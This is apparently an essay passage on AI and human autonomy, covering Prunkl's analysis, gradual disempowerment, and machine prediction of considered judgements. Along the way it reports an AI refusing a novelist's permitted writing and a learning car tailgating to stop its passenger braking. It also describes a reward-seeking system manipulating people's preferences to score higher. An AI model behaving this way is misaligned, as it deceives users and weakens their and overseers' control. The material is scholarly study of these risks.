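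Randomly checking results that look normal directly counters biased error-checking. To get the best mark on the scorecard, a company must carefully check at least 10% of these normal-looking results. People can also write down their own view before a meeting so that they don't anchor on someone else's. Close calls are also informative, but organisations often treat them as proof that their safeguards work, so managers need to reward employees who report them. Sandberg stresses that telling people to be less biased won't work and that a company has to build the checks into its routine.

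The working party also recommends training people to cope when a model fails, as pilots practise landing by hand. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that occasional practice without AI is enough. Those doctors still did hundreds of colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, and their detection rate fell anyway, though the fall may not have been real.

Model diversity is the hardest remedy to achieve, because the company that pays for an unusual model gets only part of the benefit. The rest goes to the market as a whole, which becomes less likely to fail all at once. The working party therefore wants regulators to tolerate well-argued differences between companies' estimates. It also proposes an industry-wide exercise to find out what would happen if a major model proved seriously flawed.

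An insurer could take a cheaper step by itself and have its underwriters price one policy in 20 before they see the model's figure. The underwriters would get regular practice without anchoring on the model, and the company would build a record of where the two disagree. Because floods are rare, this record would seldom prove which was right, but the company could use it to choose which estimates to check, instead of relying on which results happened to surprise someone.

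## What delegation does to human autonomy

People who let AI decide what they study, how they invest or which news they read may lose some of their autonomy, the capacity to govern their own lives, even if the AI chooses well. The effect is narrower for an underwriter who lets a model set her prices, because she may lose a skill but can still run her life as before.

The philosopher Carina Prunkl has analysed this loss in several papers. She was a senior research scholar at FHI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Carina Prunkl*, and Chartable lists a January 2020 talk that she and Allan Dafoe gave as FHI members. By December 2020 she had moved to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, though the University of Oxford's *Does AI threaten Human Autonomy?* still describes her as a research affiliate of GovAI, then part of FHI. Her papers on autonomy list other affiliations, so they are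 not FHI's own work.

### Agency and authenticity

Governments and expert groups often call for protecting human autonomy from AI, but they ask for different things. A European Commission expert group wants to protect people from AI that coerces, deceives or manipulates them, while under other guidelines people should keep the power to decide. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, points out that stopping voter manipulation takes quite different measures from ensuring that a passenger in a driverless car can take control. She explains the difference by dividing autonomy into two parts.

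- Authenticity means that people's beliefs, values and motives are their own, and not the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence.
- Agency means that people can act on those beliefs and values, which requires meaningful options.

Someone can have authenticity without agency, or the reverse. If a bank's automated system refuses a woman a loan, she knows what she wants but can't have it, so the refusal limits her agency. A man who watches videos until two every morning has plenty of other options, but his authenticity suffers if the platform exploits what he finds hard to resist and he would disapprove of the habit on reflection. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, uses automated loan decisions and manipulative recommendations as her examples of harm.

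AI can also support both parts of autonomy. It can help a doctor notice a bias in her reasoning, so that her diagnosis rests on the evidence she meant to rely on. A driverless car can take a blind man to places he could not easily reach alone.

One of Prunkl's examples of manipulation is a 2014 experiment in which researchers changed Facebook users' feeds without telling them. Users who saw mostly negative posts from their friends wrote more negative posts themselves, and users who saw mostly positive posts wrote more positive ones. Prunkl counts this as manipulation because the influence was hidden and worked through people's empathy, even though the posts don't prove that users' moods changed.

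Authenticity can also suffer without any attempt at manipulation. The philosopher Jon Elster described a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides that it never wanted them. People adapt their preferences to the available options in the same way, and a recommendation algorithm narrows the options they see. Prunkl cites experiments by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues in which an algorithm's recommendations influenced how highly people rated videos. Such adaptation is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning, though. Someone who hears only jazz for a year may come to love it because they have learned to follow it, and that love is authentic.

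Under agency, Prunkl lists lost opportunities, such as when a racially biased algorithm keeps patients from getting health care, and lost freedoms, such as when AI makes mass surveillance possible. She adds paternalism, in which a system overrides people for their own good, and the loss of competence from handing over too many decisions. In 2024, however, she grouped the competence to think a decision through with authenticity. It seems to belong with both agency and authenticity. Someone who can no longer compare two mortgages has lost some of their power to act and is also less able to tell whether their choice suits their own aims.

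### Must people lose autonomy when machines gain it?

Engineers call a system autonomous when it works without human control. Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls warned in 2019 that growth in this artificial autonomy may undermine human autonomy, and others have written of transferring autonomy from people to machines, as if there were a fixed amount of it. Prunkl replies that the word has two meanings. A warehouse robot that works unsupervised has no values of its own to live by, so it has not gained the kind of autonomy that people fear losing.

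Prunkl considers the two parts of human autonomy, authenticity and agency, separately. A system's independence doesn't determine its effect on authenticity, because a system that works without supervision can manipulate people or help them think more clearly, depending on how its makers designed it and how its owners use it. For agency, she imagines that Sarah is unusually busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping, telling him to choose what he wants. Nobody forces Sarah to ask him or to eat what he buys, so she has delegated a task without giving up any autonomy. Prunkl thinks the same holds when people knowingly and voluntarily delegate a task to AI.

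Prunkl concludes that there is no inherent trade-off between human autonomy and the autonomy of machines. This is convincing, but there can still be a trade-off in practice. Similarly, a fast car endangers nobody on an empty track, but higher speeds cause more deaths on most streets. A system that works without supervision gives people fewer chances to notice what it is doing and stop it. Prunkl acknowledges that risks to agency may become more pressing as such systems spread.

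The comparison with Sarah also covers only people who delegate their own decisions. When a bank hands its lending decisions to software, the bank consents, but the decisions affect the applicants. Floridi and Cowls want humans to choose which decisions they delegate and to be able to take them back. Prunkl notes that it is unclear which humans they mean. If they mean the bank's directors, the bank already meets this requirement, but if they mean the applicants, almost no automated lender does.

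### Tools and agents

In 2024 Prunkl added a distinction between two roles AI can play. It is a tool when people use it to reach an end by means they have chosen, and it acts as an agent when it finds means nobody planned.

In 2017, El Mahdi El Mhamdi and colleagues described two self-driving cars on a narrow lane, each learning by trial and error to arrive safely and as soon as possible. Adam, the passenger in the front car, is nervous and keeps braking, which also delays Beatrix in the car behind. But he doesn't dare to brake when her car is very close. Her car may therefore learn to tailgate his, which takes away his control over his own journey, although nobody programmed it to do that. The example belongs to a line of research on interrupting machines safely, to which FHI's Stuart Armstrong had contributed.

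Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of harm.

| | AI as a tool | AI as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to authenticity | Researchers use Facebook's feed to influence users' emotions | An algorithm discovers that ever more extreme videos keep people watching |
| Harm to agency | A government uses facial recognition to follow its critics | A self-driving car tailgates another so that its passenger won't brake |

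Preventing harm from AI tools requires rules about who may use them and for what. Preventing harm from AI agents also requires safer engineering, because a well-meaning owner can cause such harm by accident. Prunkl warns that real cases often mix the two, as YouTube's recommendations did. YouTube wanted its algorithm to suggest relevant videos and measured relevance by how long people kept watching. The algorithm came to favour conspiracy theories, though nobody had programmed it to. YouTube profited from the extra viewing, and Prunkl thinks it at least tolerated the result, so better engineering alone would not have removed the company's motive.

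### When delegation becomes dependence

Suppose Sarah had no time to shop and had to ask John. Prunkl doesn't think that needing him would by itself take away her autonomy. Everyone depends on other people, and on technologies such as fire and electricity, so nobody would be autonomous if autonomy required independence. Prunkl cares whether a dependence is legitimate and morally defensible, but she doesn't say what makes it so.

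How delegation affects autonomy depends partly on what people rely on the technology for. A household can't easily do without electricity, but the family still decides whether to cook dinner or watch a film. An AI assistant that picks the dinner, the film and the friends to invite takes over those decisions.

Autonomy also depends on how hard it would be to take the decisions back. Suppose Tom lets an AI assistant manage his savings. In the first year he could take over again in an evening. Five years later the assistant has spread his money over 30 accounts, he has forgotten how his pension works, and his bank expects replies within minutes. Tom agreed to every step, but he never agreed to become dependent on the assistant, so his consent at the start is weak evidence that he still governs his own finances. The assistant's makers could protect him by keeping his affairs simple enough for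 him to take over, even if this earned him slightly less.

Autonomy doesn't always require being able to reverse a decision, however. A gambler who has betting sites block him for a year, with no way to lift the ban, uses his autonomy to defend a settled aim against a passing urge. Unlike Tom, he chose to lose that option, knew what it involved and set an end date.

The hardest case is someone who thinks carefully and then asks an AI to make every important decision for the rest of their life. Philosophers disagree about whether this choice is autonomous. On procedural accounts of autonomy, it could be, because what matters is how people came to endorse a desire. Some substantive accounts also restrict what people can autonomously want, and rule out a wish to be enslaved, for example. Both sides have a point, because the choice can be autonomous even if the person no longer governs their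 own life afterward.

### Would you endorse it on reflection?

Everyone's values come partly from parents, friends and advertisers, so authenticity can't require freedom from influence. Prunkl draws on a test by the philosopher John Christman, under which a desire is authentic if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically. She infers that researchers can't tell whether a system is manipulative just by watching what its users do. They also have to give users a chance to reflect, then ask them whether they endorse their decisions.

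Suppose 1,000 people use a video app, and 850 of them say they are happy with how they spend their time on it. Researchers then explain how the app chooses videos, show people what it left out, and ask again. This time only 600 say they are happy. The 250 who changed their minds are good evidence that the app was steering people in ways they didn't want, even though this couldn't be seen in the usage figures.

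The app may still have harmed the 600 who are still happy, since it may have shaped the standards they use when they reflect. People who grow up under oppressive norms often come to embrace them. Christman therefore requires that nothing distorts the reflection itself. Prunkl argues that a recommendation algorithm can distort it, since users usually can't change its pattern or see the options it hides. But a stricter test is also harder to carry out, because a researcher can show people some of what they missed but can't give them ten years of different viewing.

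Endorsement can also come too late to excuse what happened. Suppose a student asks an AI system about degrees, and it leaves out every music course because the company behind it earns a fee from engineering schools. He becomes an engineer, loves the work, and at 40 is glad it happened, even after learning about the fee. By Christman's test, his love of engineering is authentic. The company still wronged him, because it deceived him about a major choice and had no way of knowing that he would be glad. So although the test is a good way to tell whether a person's desires are his own, it is a poor way to decide what companies may do. Honest advice can also fail the test if the person who took it later feels that the resulting life was never theirs.

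Other influences are so slight that hardly anyone would object to them. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, Anders Sandberg describes asking a language model for help with a novel. It works well until the sex scene, which the model refuses to write. He could run a less capable model on his own computer or leave the scene out. If many writers leave it out, the texts that train the next models will contain fewer such scenes, and those models will be even less likely to write them. Novels would then change without anyone having decided that they should, though no single writer would lose much. Sandberg attributes the refusals to American companies' fear of lawsuits and bad reviews.

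### How reasonable delegations add up

People could lose influence over society as a whole in a similar way. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argue that people could lose control of their future without any machine rebelling, as AI replaces human work and thought in the economy, culture and government. They call this gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, the lead author, was a research fellow at FHI before he co-founded the research group ACS, according to MATS's *Jan Kulveit*.

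The argument begins with the reasons that institutions serve people. People steer them openly by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human labour and thinking, which gives people a less obvious kind of influence. A factory owner needs workers to turn up, and a government that wants to crush a protest needs police officers who will obey. Workers and officers can refuse, so those in charge have a reason to keep them reasonably content even between elections.

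Competition pushes organisations to rely less on people. Suppose ten haulage firms each charge £100 for a delivery that costs them £96, including the time of a manager who approves every route and price. One firm lets its software decide without approval, which cuts its cost to £91, and lowers its price to £95. The other nine would lose £1 on every delivery if they matched that price and kept the approval step, so they drop it too. This can happen even if all ten managers wanted to keep the checks, because a firm that kept them alone would have to lose money or charge more than its competitors.

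Firms that delegate decisions to software don't always outcompete those that keep their managers. If unchecked software made mistakes that cost a firm more than £5 per delivery, the firms with managers would do better. The danger is greatest when the mistakes harm someone else, such as residents whose street fills with lorries, because no firm then has a financial reason to take that harm into account.

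Sandberg expects the pressure to follow AI advice to spread from companies to governments. Once AI gives better advice than people, managers who ignore it will do worse, and shareholders will replace them. A president who ignores it will be at a disadvantage against one who listens. Officials will promise to keep a human in the loop, but in a crisis that human will be too slow. Sandberg says that a drone pilot's job increasingly consists of approving the system's requests and taking the blame if something goes wrong. He has heard military people say that they don't want to remove the pilot but would have to if their adversaries did, and merely suspecting that an adversary is doing so is enough to start work on it.

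The more successful this delegation is, the less the state depends on taxing people's wages, which weakens an overlooked source of their influence over it. Suppose a state gets £80 of every £100 in revenue from taxes on wages and £20 from taxes on companies. If the government neglects schools and hospitals, its revenue will soon suffer. If AI does most of the work and the proportions reverse, the same neglect costs the state far less. Citizens can still vote the government out, but it has one less reason to look after them. Their votes may also give them less influence if AI produces most of the news and entertainment that shape how people vote.

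All of this can happen even if every decision is reasonable. Someone asking Prunkl's two questions, whether a system distorts people's beliefs and whether it limits their options, would find little wrong with any one of the haulage firms. Assessors who examine systems one at a time will therefore miss the problem, just as an insurer can't detect systemic risk by examining only its own staff.

### Sandberg and the serfdom conclusion

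Sandberg's book *Law, Liberty and Leviathan* approaches the same problem through law and political philosophy. He began this work before FHI closed and presented it at a seminar of the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm while he held posts there and at FHI (Sandberg 2023, *Serf's up*). He has since left Oxford, and Foresight Institute's *Law, Liberty and Leviathan* lists only his Stockholm affiliation.

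The title refers to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people need a powerful ruler, the Leviathan, to stop them from fighting each other. Bostrom's version is the singleton, a single decision-maker strong enough to solve the world's coordination problems. Sandberg and his collaborators argue that societies already have something like this in the law. No one person runs it, but it makes behaviour predictable enough for cooperation to be worthwhile. A shopkeeper can send goods to a stranger because both know what will happen if the stranger doesn't pay. They see law, markets and even queues as a kind of shared thinking that solves problems too hard for any individual.

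Shared thinking has so far depended on free human choices. For example, a market arrives at a good price for bread because millions of people each decide what bread is worth to them. In *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, Sandberg suggests that AI could take over this work, making human autonomy "merely optional" for producing wealth. AI systems might then disempower people without anyone intending it. Or it might become rational for people to trade their autonomy for peace and prosperity, which Sandberg calls "the serfdom conclusion".

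Sandberg is a member of a related project at Stockholm University on what this would mean for the law. Lawyers and economists have often defended individual liberty, equality before the law and the duty to keep promises as conditions for a productive economy. Stockholm University's *Research project Law, Singletons, and Leviathan* asks whether societies should discard these values if a computer can produce more without them, and calls that conclusion "seemingly unattractive".

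As a claim about what people ought to do, the conclusion is easy to reject, because it follows only if freedom is valuable solely for what it produces. Prunkl notes that many people consider autonomy a fundamental value, and someone who holds that view can consistently accept a poorer but freer society.

Competition between countries could lead people to give up control over decisions they want to keep. Suppose a country keeps human judgement in its economy and its annual growth is three percentage points lower as a result. A rival that was equally rich at the start would be about twice as rich after 24 years, and could spend the difference on its army. Citizens of the first country might then give up their freedoms because they felt unsafe, even though they valued them as much as ever. Nobody knows whether growth would fall by anywhere near that much, and a country could limit the loss by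 keeping human judgement only where people care most about it.

### Can people keep their influence?

One reply is that AI could make people more powerful, provided it does what they want. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes that AI agents could bargain on people's behalf over the harms they do to each other. Suppose a factory's night shift disturbs 2,000 residents, each of whom would pay £30 a year for quiet. Together they would pay £60,000, and quiet would cost the factory only £40,000, so a deal would benefit everyone. Such deals don't happen today because organising 2,000 people takes too much time. If each resident had an agent to negotiate for them, reaching a deal could take minutes.

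AI could also carry people's wishes to governments. Sandberg estimated that American voters send their government only about half a bit of information per second through elections, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. AI systems could gather people's views in far more detail and far more often.

These are real benefits, but an agent can bargain only with what its owner has. If the residents have lost their wages to automation, they can't offer the factory £60,000, however well their agents negotiate. The factory would have agents as well, and probably better ones. Sandberg expects bad actors to have endless digital lawyers, so other people will need their own just to fend off frivolous lawsuits.

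Obedient AI also doesn't remove competitive pressure. In the haulage example, the software at all ten firms did exactly what its owners wanted, and the managers still lost control. To prevent this, AI would have to serve people in general, not just the organisation that runs it, or the firms would need a rule that binds them all.

A rule of that kind is the obvious remedy, and people can still vote for one. A law requiring a manager's approval for every delivery would let all ten firms keep their managers without losing customers to each other. States could also tax companies that use AI and share the money, or give every citizen shares in them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people who remain much richer than AI systems would also keep their influence over culture, because they would decide what to buy. Some would fall for content that exploits their weaknesses, but they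 would visibly do badly and lose status to people who chose more wisely.

Kulveit answers in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that each of these remedies is reasonable but relies on another institution to make it work. For example, a citizen whose income depends on a tax needs a government that still has a reason to collect it for her. States can regulate the economy, culture can influence states, and economic power can shape culture, but all of them are coming to rely less on people at the same time.

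This reply shows only that the safeguards could fail together, as insurers can when they share a model. People have the most influence now, while institutions still need them, and they could use it to pass laws that later governments would find hard to undo. A constitution can't enforce itself, but judges, officials and voters can unite to defend it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also disputes that all humans would lose economic power, and expects it to become concentrated among some of them instead. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores a similar outcome, in which AI as capable as people concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He considers this extreme unlikely, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Most people would lose nearly as much agency under a few owners of AI as under systems that nobody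 controls. The remedies differ, though, because breaking up companies and sharing out their wealth would help against the owners, but would do little if competition forced the smaller companies to delegate just as much to AI.

Useful measures of whether any of this is happening would include how often people overrule a system when they disagree with it, how hard it is for them to stop using it, and how much of a state's revenue still comes from human work. Counting how often people follow AI's advice would not be enough, because a person can defer to someone else without losing anything, as Sarah does when she eats whatever John buys.

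The speed of the change is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted AI progress. Mass unemployment could interrupt it, for instance if voters turned against AI or people could no longer afford what it produced. A pause could delay the change, but it would not by itself return decisions to people, because the haulage firms would still have their software and the managers would already be gone.

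Institutions may slow the delegation of decisions to AI. Sandberg points out that a clip-on blood oxygen monitor spread through the world's intensive care units in ten years because nobody had to work differently, while keyhole surgery took about a generation of surgeons. He expects doctors, lawyers and civil servants to fight hard against their own replacement. They will often do so out of self-interest, and some of the delay will hurt patients and taxpayers. But as long as hospitals, courts and ministries still need their staff, those staff can refuse an order, and the public has more time to decide which decisions to keep.

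## Predicting what people would decide after careful thought

Hospitals, courts and ministries can keep human judgement in their decisions only if they have enough people with enough time to think. Researchers at FHI and Ought, a research organisation, tested whether software could help when people or time are short by predicting deliberative judgements, the views people would reach after time, research and reflection. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) reports that the software had little success. Language models have since become fairly good at predicting what people think now, but they are much worse at predicting how careful thought would change their views.

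### What human attention costs

An earlier study, which FHI helped to fund, shows how fast the cost of supervising a machine can grow. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch a program learn the video game Pong and block certain moves that they had declared forbidden. They calculated the labour with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

C is the total time the person spends watching, and t is the time they take over each observation. N is the number of forbidden moves the person had to label, and ρ is the number of observations it takes to see one such move. For Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was about four and a half hours.

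Supervision took this little time only because the program kept trying forbidden moves. Once it had learned to avoid them, it tried one about once in 100,000 observations, and at that rate a person would have had to watch non-stop for 110 days to see the same 120 examples. A well-behaved system therefore takes longer to supervise, because the person has to watch more good behaviour to see each mistake.

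Harder tasks take more of the person's time, because there are more kinds of mistakes to label and some can happen only at a late stage. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a program might play 100 million frames before reaching every room with a ledge it could fall off. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing it would take a person at least a year.

This assumes that people can spot a mistake at a glance. Evans and colleagues give the example of a student who wants recommendations for accurate video lectures. If checking the facts in one lecture takes five hours, checking 10,000 lectures would take 50,000 hours, or nearly 30 years of full-time work.

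### The 2018 experiment

People could give 600 lectures a 30-second look in the five hours it takes to check one carefully. A quick look is enough to reject a lecture that is inaudible or off topic, but not one that sounds convincing despite being full of errors. Evans and colleagues hoped that software could learn from a few slow judgements when to trust the quick ones, and then predict the slow judgements that nobody had time to make.

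They tested this on two tasks with volunteers recruited through social media. In one, people estimated without looking anything up how likely a numerical claim was to be true, such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg". In the other, they judged claims by American politicians and could search the web. Each person gave a quick answer and then had two chances to revise it.

| | Numerical claims | Political claims |
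|---|---|---|
| Time for the quick answer | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for the medium answer | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Extra time for the slow answer | 180 seconds | 360 seconds |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Judgements | 18,577 | 7,974 |

The researchers then tried several prediction methods. Some used collaborative filtering, which shops use to recommend products. It predicts one person's rating from those of people with similar tastes. Another method, a regression, pooled everyone's answers to the same question. The researchers also repeated the test with only about 3% of the slow judgements available to the software, to imitate a project that could collect few of them.

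The scores below are average squared errors, so lower is better. For example, predicting 60% for someone who said 80% gives a squared error of 0.2², or 0.04.

| Method | Numerical, all slow judgements | Numerical, about 3% | Political, all slow judgements | Political, about 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Collaborative filtering, nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
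| Collaborative filtering, singular value decomposition | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Collaborative filtering, neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Regression on pooled answers | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Predict the true answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

The best method was the regression, which ignored both who was answering and the content of the question. Its error was 29% lower than that of always predicting 50% on the numerical claims, but only 10% lower on the political ones. It predicted what people in general thought about a question that others had already answered, so it could not predict answers to a new question or explain why people's judgements differed.

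When predicting people's judgements, a program that always gave the correct answer did much worse than one that always gave 50%, because people hedge and are sometimes wrong. For a question of fact, a user would normally want the right answer, but a predicted judgement is more useful when the answer depends on what the person cares about. The researchers started a task of this kind, in which scientists rated how useful papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

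Evans and colleagues blame their data for the weak results. The slow judgements were more accurate than the quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Half the participants answered no more than five questions in a task, so real differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. And with fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the software couldn't learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it hard.

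The experiment was a weak test of the idea. People had at most about four minutes to give their "slow" answers on the numerical claims and eight on the political ones, and they could stop sooner. With 97% of the slow judgements hidden, the best methods kept about two-thirds of their small advantage over guessing 50%. If quick and slow answers are much alike, however, the software could do this by substituting quick answers for slow ones, without having learned when to trust them.

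### Language models as stand-ins

Language models can use both the content of a question and much richer information about the person answering it. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted how each person had answered survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and family. Given only basic facts such as age and race, it was right 60.4% of the time, hardly better than always choosing the most common answer (59.3%). Given the interview and the person's other survey answers, it was right 72.8% of the time. Participants gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time, so the model came fairly close to a practical limit on accuracy.

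It did less well at predicting what people do. In games played for real money, the interviews did not improve its predictions, which were no more accurate than assuming everyone would make the average choice. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a similar gap in another set of simulations, each based on more than 500 answers from one person. The simulations predicted 71.7% of answers correctly but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects researchers had found in the real people.

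These are mostly predictions of answers that people gave without much thought. Researchers could test predictions of considered views against deliberative polls. The organisers survey a representative group, give its members balanced information, bring them together to discuss it and question experts, and then survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that average opinions often shift substantially.

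In 2017 South Korea held such a poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, support for building rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after they studied the issue, and was 59.2% after three days of discussion. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, used six language models to simulate the panel. Initial support ranged from 29% to 89% across the models, and after the simulated discussion all six had a majority against building. The simulated citizens changed their positions about as much when they couldn't see what the others had written, so discussion explains little of the change.

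In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) compared five models with 526 American voters who had taken part in a similar event. The voters' hostility to the opposing party fell slightly after the event, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Three other models correctly showed a fall, but one five to seven times too large, and DeepSeek V3's simulated voters hardly changed. In two of the models, hostility fell by 0.75 points even when the simulated voters read articles about subjects like pasta and chess instead of politics.

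Both comparisons put the models at some disadvantage. The real participants had long discussions in person, and Jang and colleagues gave the models only five facts about each citizen, such as age and occupation. Simulations based on two-hour interviews might do better, but Park and colleagues did not test whether theirs could predict a change of mind after deliberation.

Models may also respond to arguments differently from people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge scientific and technical claims before and after reading a debate between two AI systems. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Most of the language models used in place of the human judges showed no comparable gain, though some were already right about 85% of the time and had less room to improve. A company that tested its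 arguments on simulated judges could therefore misjudge how people would respond.

### One choice, three readings

Suppose software could predict everything a person would do. It still wouldn't know which of their choices were mistakes, and it would need to know that to act in their interest. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Sören Mindermann, who did this work there, showed why watching people can't supply the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into two parts. The reward function R describes what the person values. The planner p describes how they turn those values into actions, including all their biases. An explanation fits if the two together produce the person's actual behaviour, π:

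p(R) = π

However, for any behaviour and any set of values, some planner makes the equation true. Suppose Nadia receives a £100 bonus. Her bank will add £10 if she saves it for a month, but she spends it that evening.

| What Nadia values | How she decides | What a machine should do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoying the money now | Always picks what she values most | Help her spend it |
| Having savings | Always picks what she values least | Lock the money away |
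| Neither | Acts from habit | Nothing, since neither outcome matters to her |

Watching Nadia for another ten years wouldn't rule out any of these readings, because whatever she does, an observer can say that she wanted to do it, wanted the opposite, or didn't care.

A friend would offer the more sensible explanation that Nadia wants savings and is usually careful, but gives in to temptation when she is tired and has money in her account. When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the explanation. The three crude readings need little more than a description of what Nadia does. The friend's explanation is probably longer because it also has to include when she is weak and by how much. Human biases involve many such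 details. Anchoring, for example, seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

One objection is that the friend's explanation could be the simplest after all, because Nadia's real values and weaknesses produced her behaviour and so may also be the shortest way to describe it. But it would be simplest by a very small margin, which is a poor basis for deciding what to do with her savings. Anyone could turn it into a crude reading by adding a few lines of code that work out what Nadia would do and then label that as what she wanted. Reversing both her values and her way of choosing takes even less code, and the resulting explanation makes identical predictions even though it has her wanting the opposite of everything she really wants.

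Looking inside a person's head might help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want his money and think she has the better cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he has the better cards. An observer who could see whether she was calculating odds or studying Bob's manner might be able to tell which. But the observer would first have to know which brain activity represented the cards and which represented Bob.

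People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. A machine needs some of these assumptions too, and can't get them just by observing behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) still treats this as a basic limit on methods that learn only from behaviour.

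The 2018 experiment relied on a normative assumption of its own, that a slow judgement is a better guide than a quick one. For factual questions the researchers could check this, and the slow answers were indeed more accurate. For personal choices nobody can check it in the same way, and people sometimes talk themselves into things. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other one. If Nadia's conclusion depends on which argument she hears first, she has more than one considered view, and software that predicts "what she would decide" has to pick one for her. (Using idealised values to guide a machine's moral decisions raises the same difficulty on a larger scale.)

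### Has the person's judgement been used or replaced?

Suppose software correctly predicts that Omar, a tenant, would renew his lease if he thought it over for a week. He still has no new lease until he signs one. Agreeing, promising and voting are acts, and predicting that someone would perform them does not mean that they have. If Omar's landlord renewed the lease based on the prediction, the software would have replaced Omar's judgement, even though he would have chosen the same thing.

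If Omar had asked the software to handle his renewals, as Sarah asked John to do her shopping, or had seen its prediction and agreed, the decision would have rested on his own judgement, and the software would have saved him some time.

Replacing a person's decision with a prediction sometimes does no harm. A spam filter predicts which messages people would delete, and few people want to do that job themselves. People lose more when they would have learned something by deciding, or when they have to answer for the result. Software can also predict a choice without reproducing the reasoning behind it. A model called Centaur, trained on over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, predicts behaviour in psychological experiments better than specialised models do. But Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls it a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". A doctor who acted on such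 a prediction of her own diagnosis might be unable to explain the diagnosis to her patient.

The case for acting on predictions is strongest for patients who can't decide for themselves. Doctors usually turn to relatives, who are supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that this standard combines a question of fact, what the patient would have decided, with a moral claim, that doctors should therefore do it. An accurate prediction settles only the question of fact. For these patients the moral claim is plausible, because following their likely wishes respects the autonomy they once had.

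In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting patients' wishes from surveys of people who are similar in traits such as age, religion and education. Critics objected that such a prediction could be correct but unrelated to the patient's own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a version that would be trained on the patient's own writings and records. They cite an early prototype by other researchers that was up to 70.6% accurate, at least as accurate as relatives are typically estimated to be.

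Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor has no useful role. If a patient's records show what they wanted, doctors can read the records. If they don't, the software falls back on what similar people want and presents the result as personal. Park and colleagues' interviews suggest that records can also contain indirect evidence. The interviews directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for working out the answers to about four in ten more. Software could be useful for this second group, especially if the clues were scattered through thousands of messages. Marchegiani's objection stands for the remaining half, so a predictor should show the evidence it used and indicate when it has none.

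Nobody can check a prediction with a patient who is unconscious. Earp and colleagues discuss the suggestion that people review and correct the software's predictions while they are well, which would avoid part of this problem. Each approved prediction would then be the patient's own decision, made in advance. This would be valuable because most people never write down their wishes, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025). Someone who only gave permission for their messages to be used in research would not have agreed to let a prediction settle their treatment.

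Healthy people can be asked what they want, so the medical argument doesn't apply to Omar. He may also change his mind. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour assumed that the way they act stays fixed. A prediction based on Omar's life up to March will miss what he learns about his neighbours in April. He needs a way to cancel the decision, and the software should ask him again from time to time.

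A machine might also change a person's mind. Armstrong and Mindermann describe software that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They show that a machine rewarded for satisfying people's preferences can gain more reward by replacing those preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy. Its later predictions would be very accurate, which is one reason accuracy alone does not show that the machine serves anyone.

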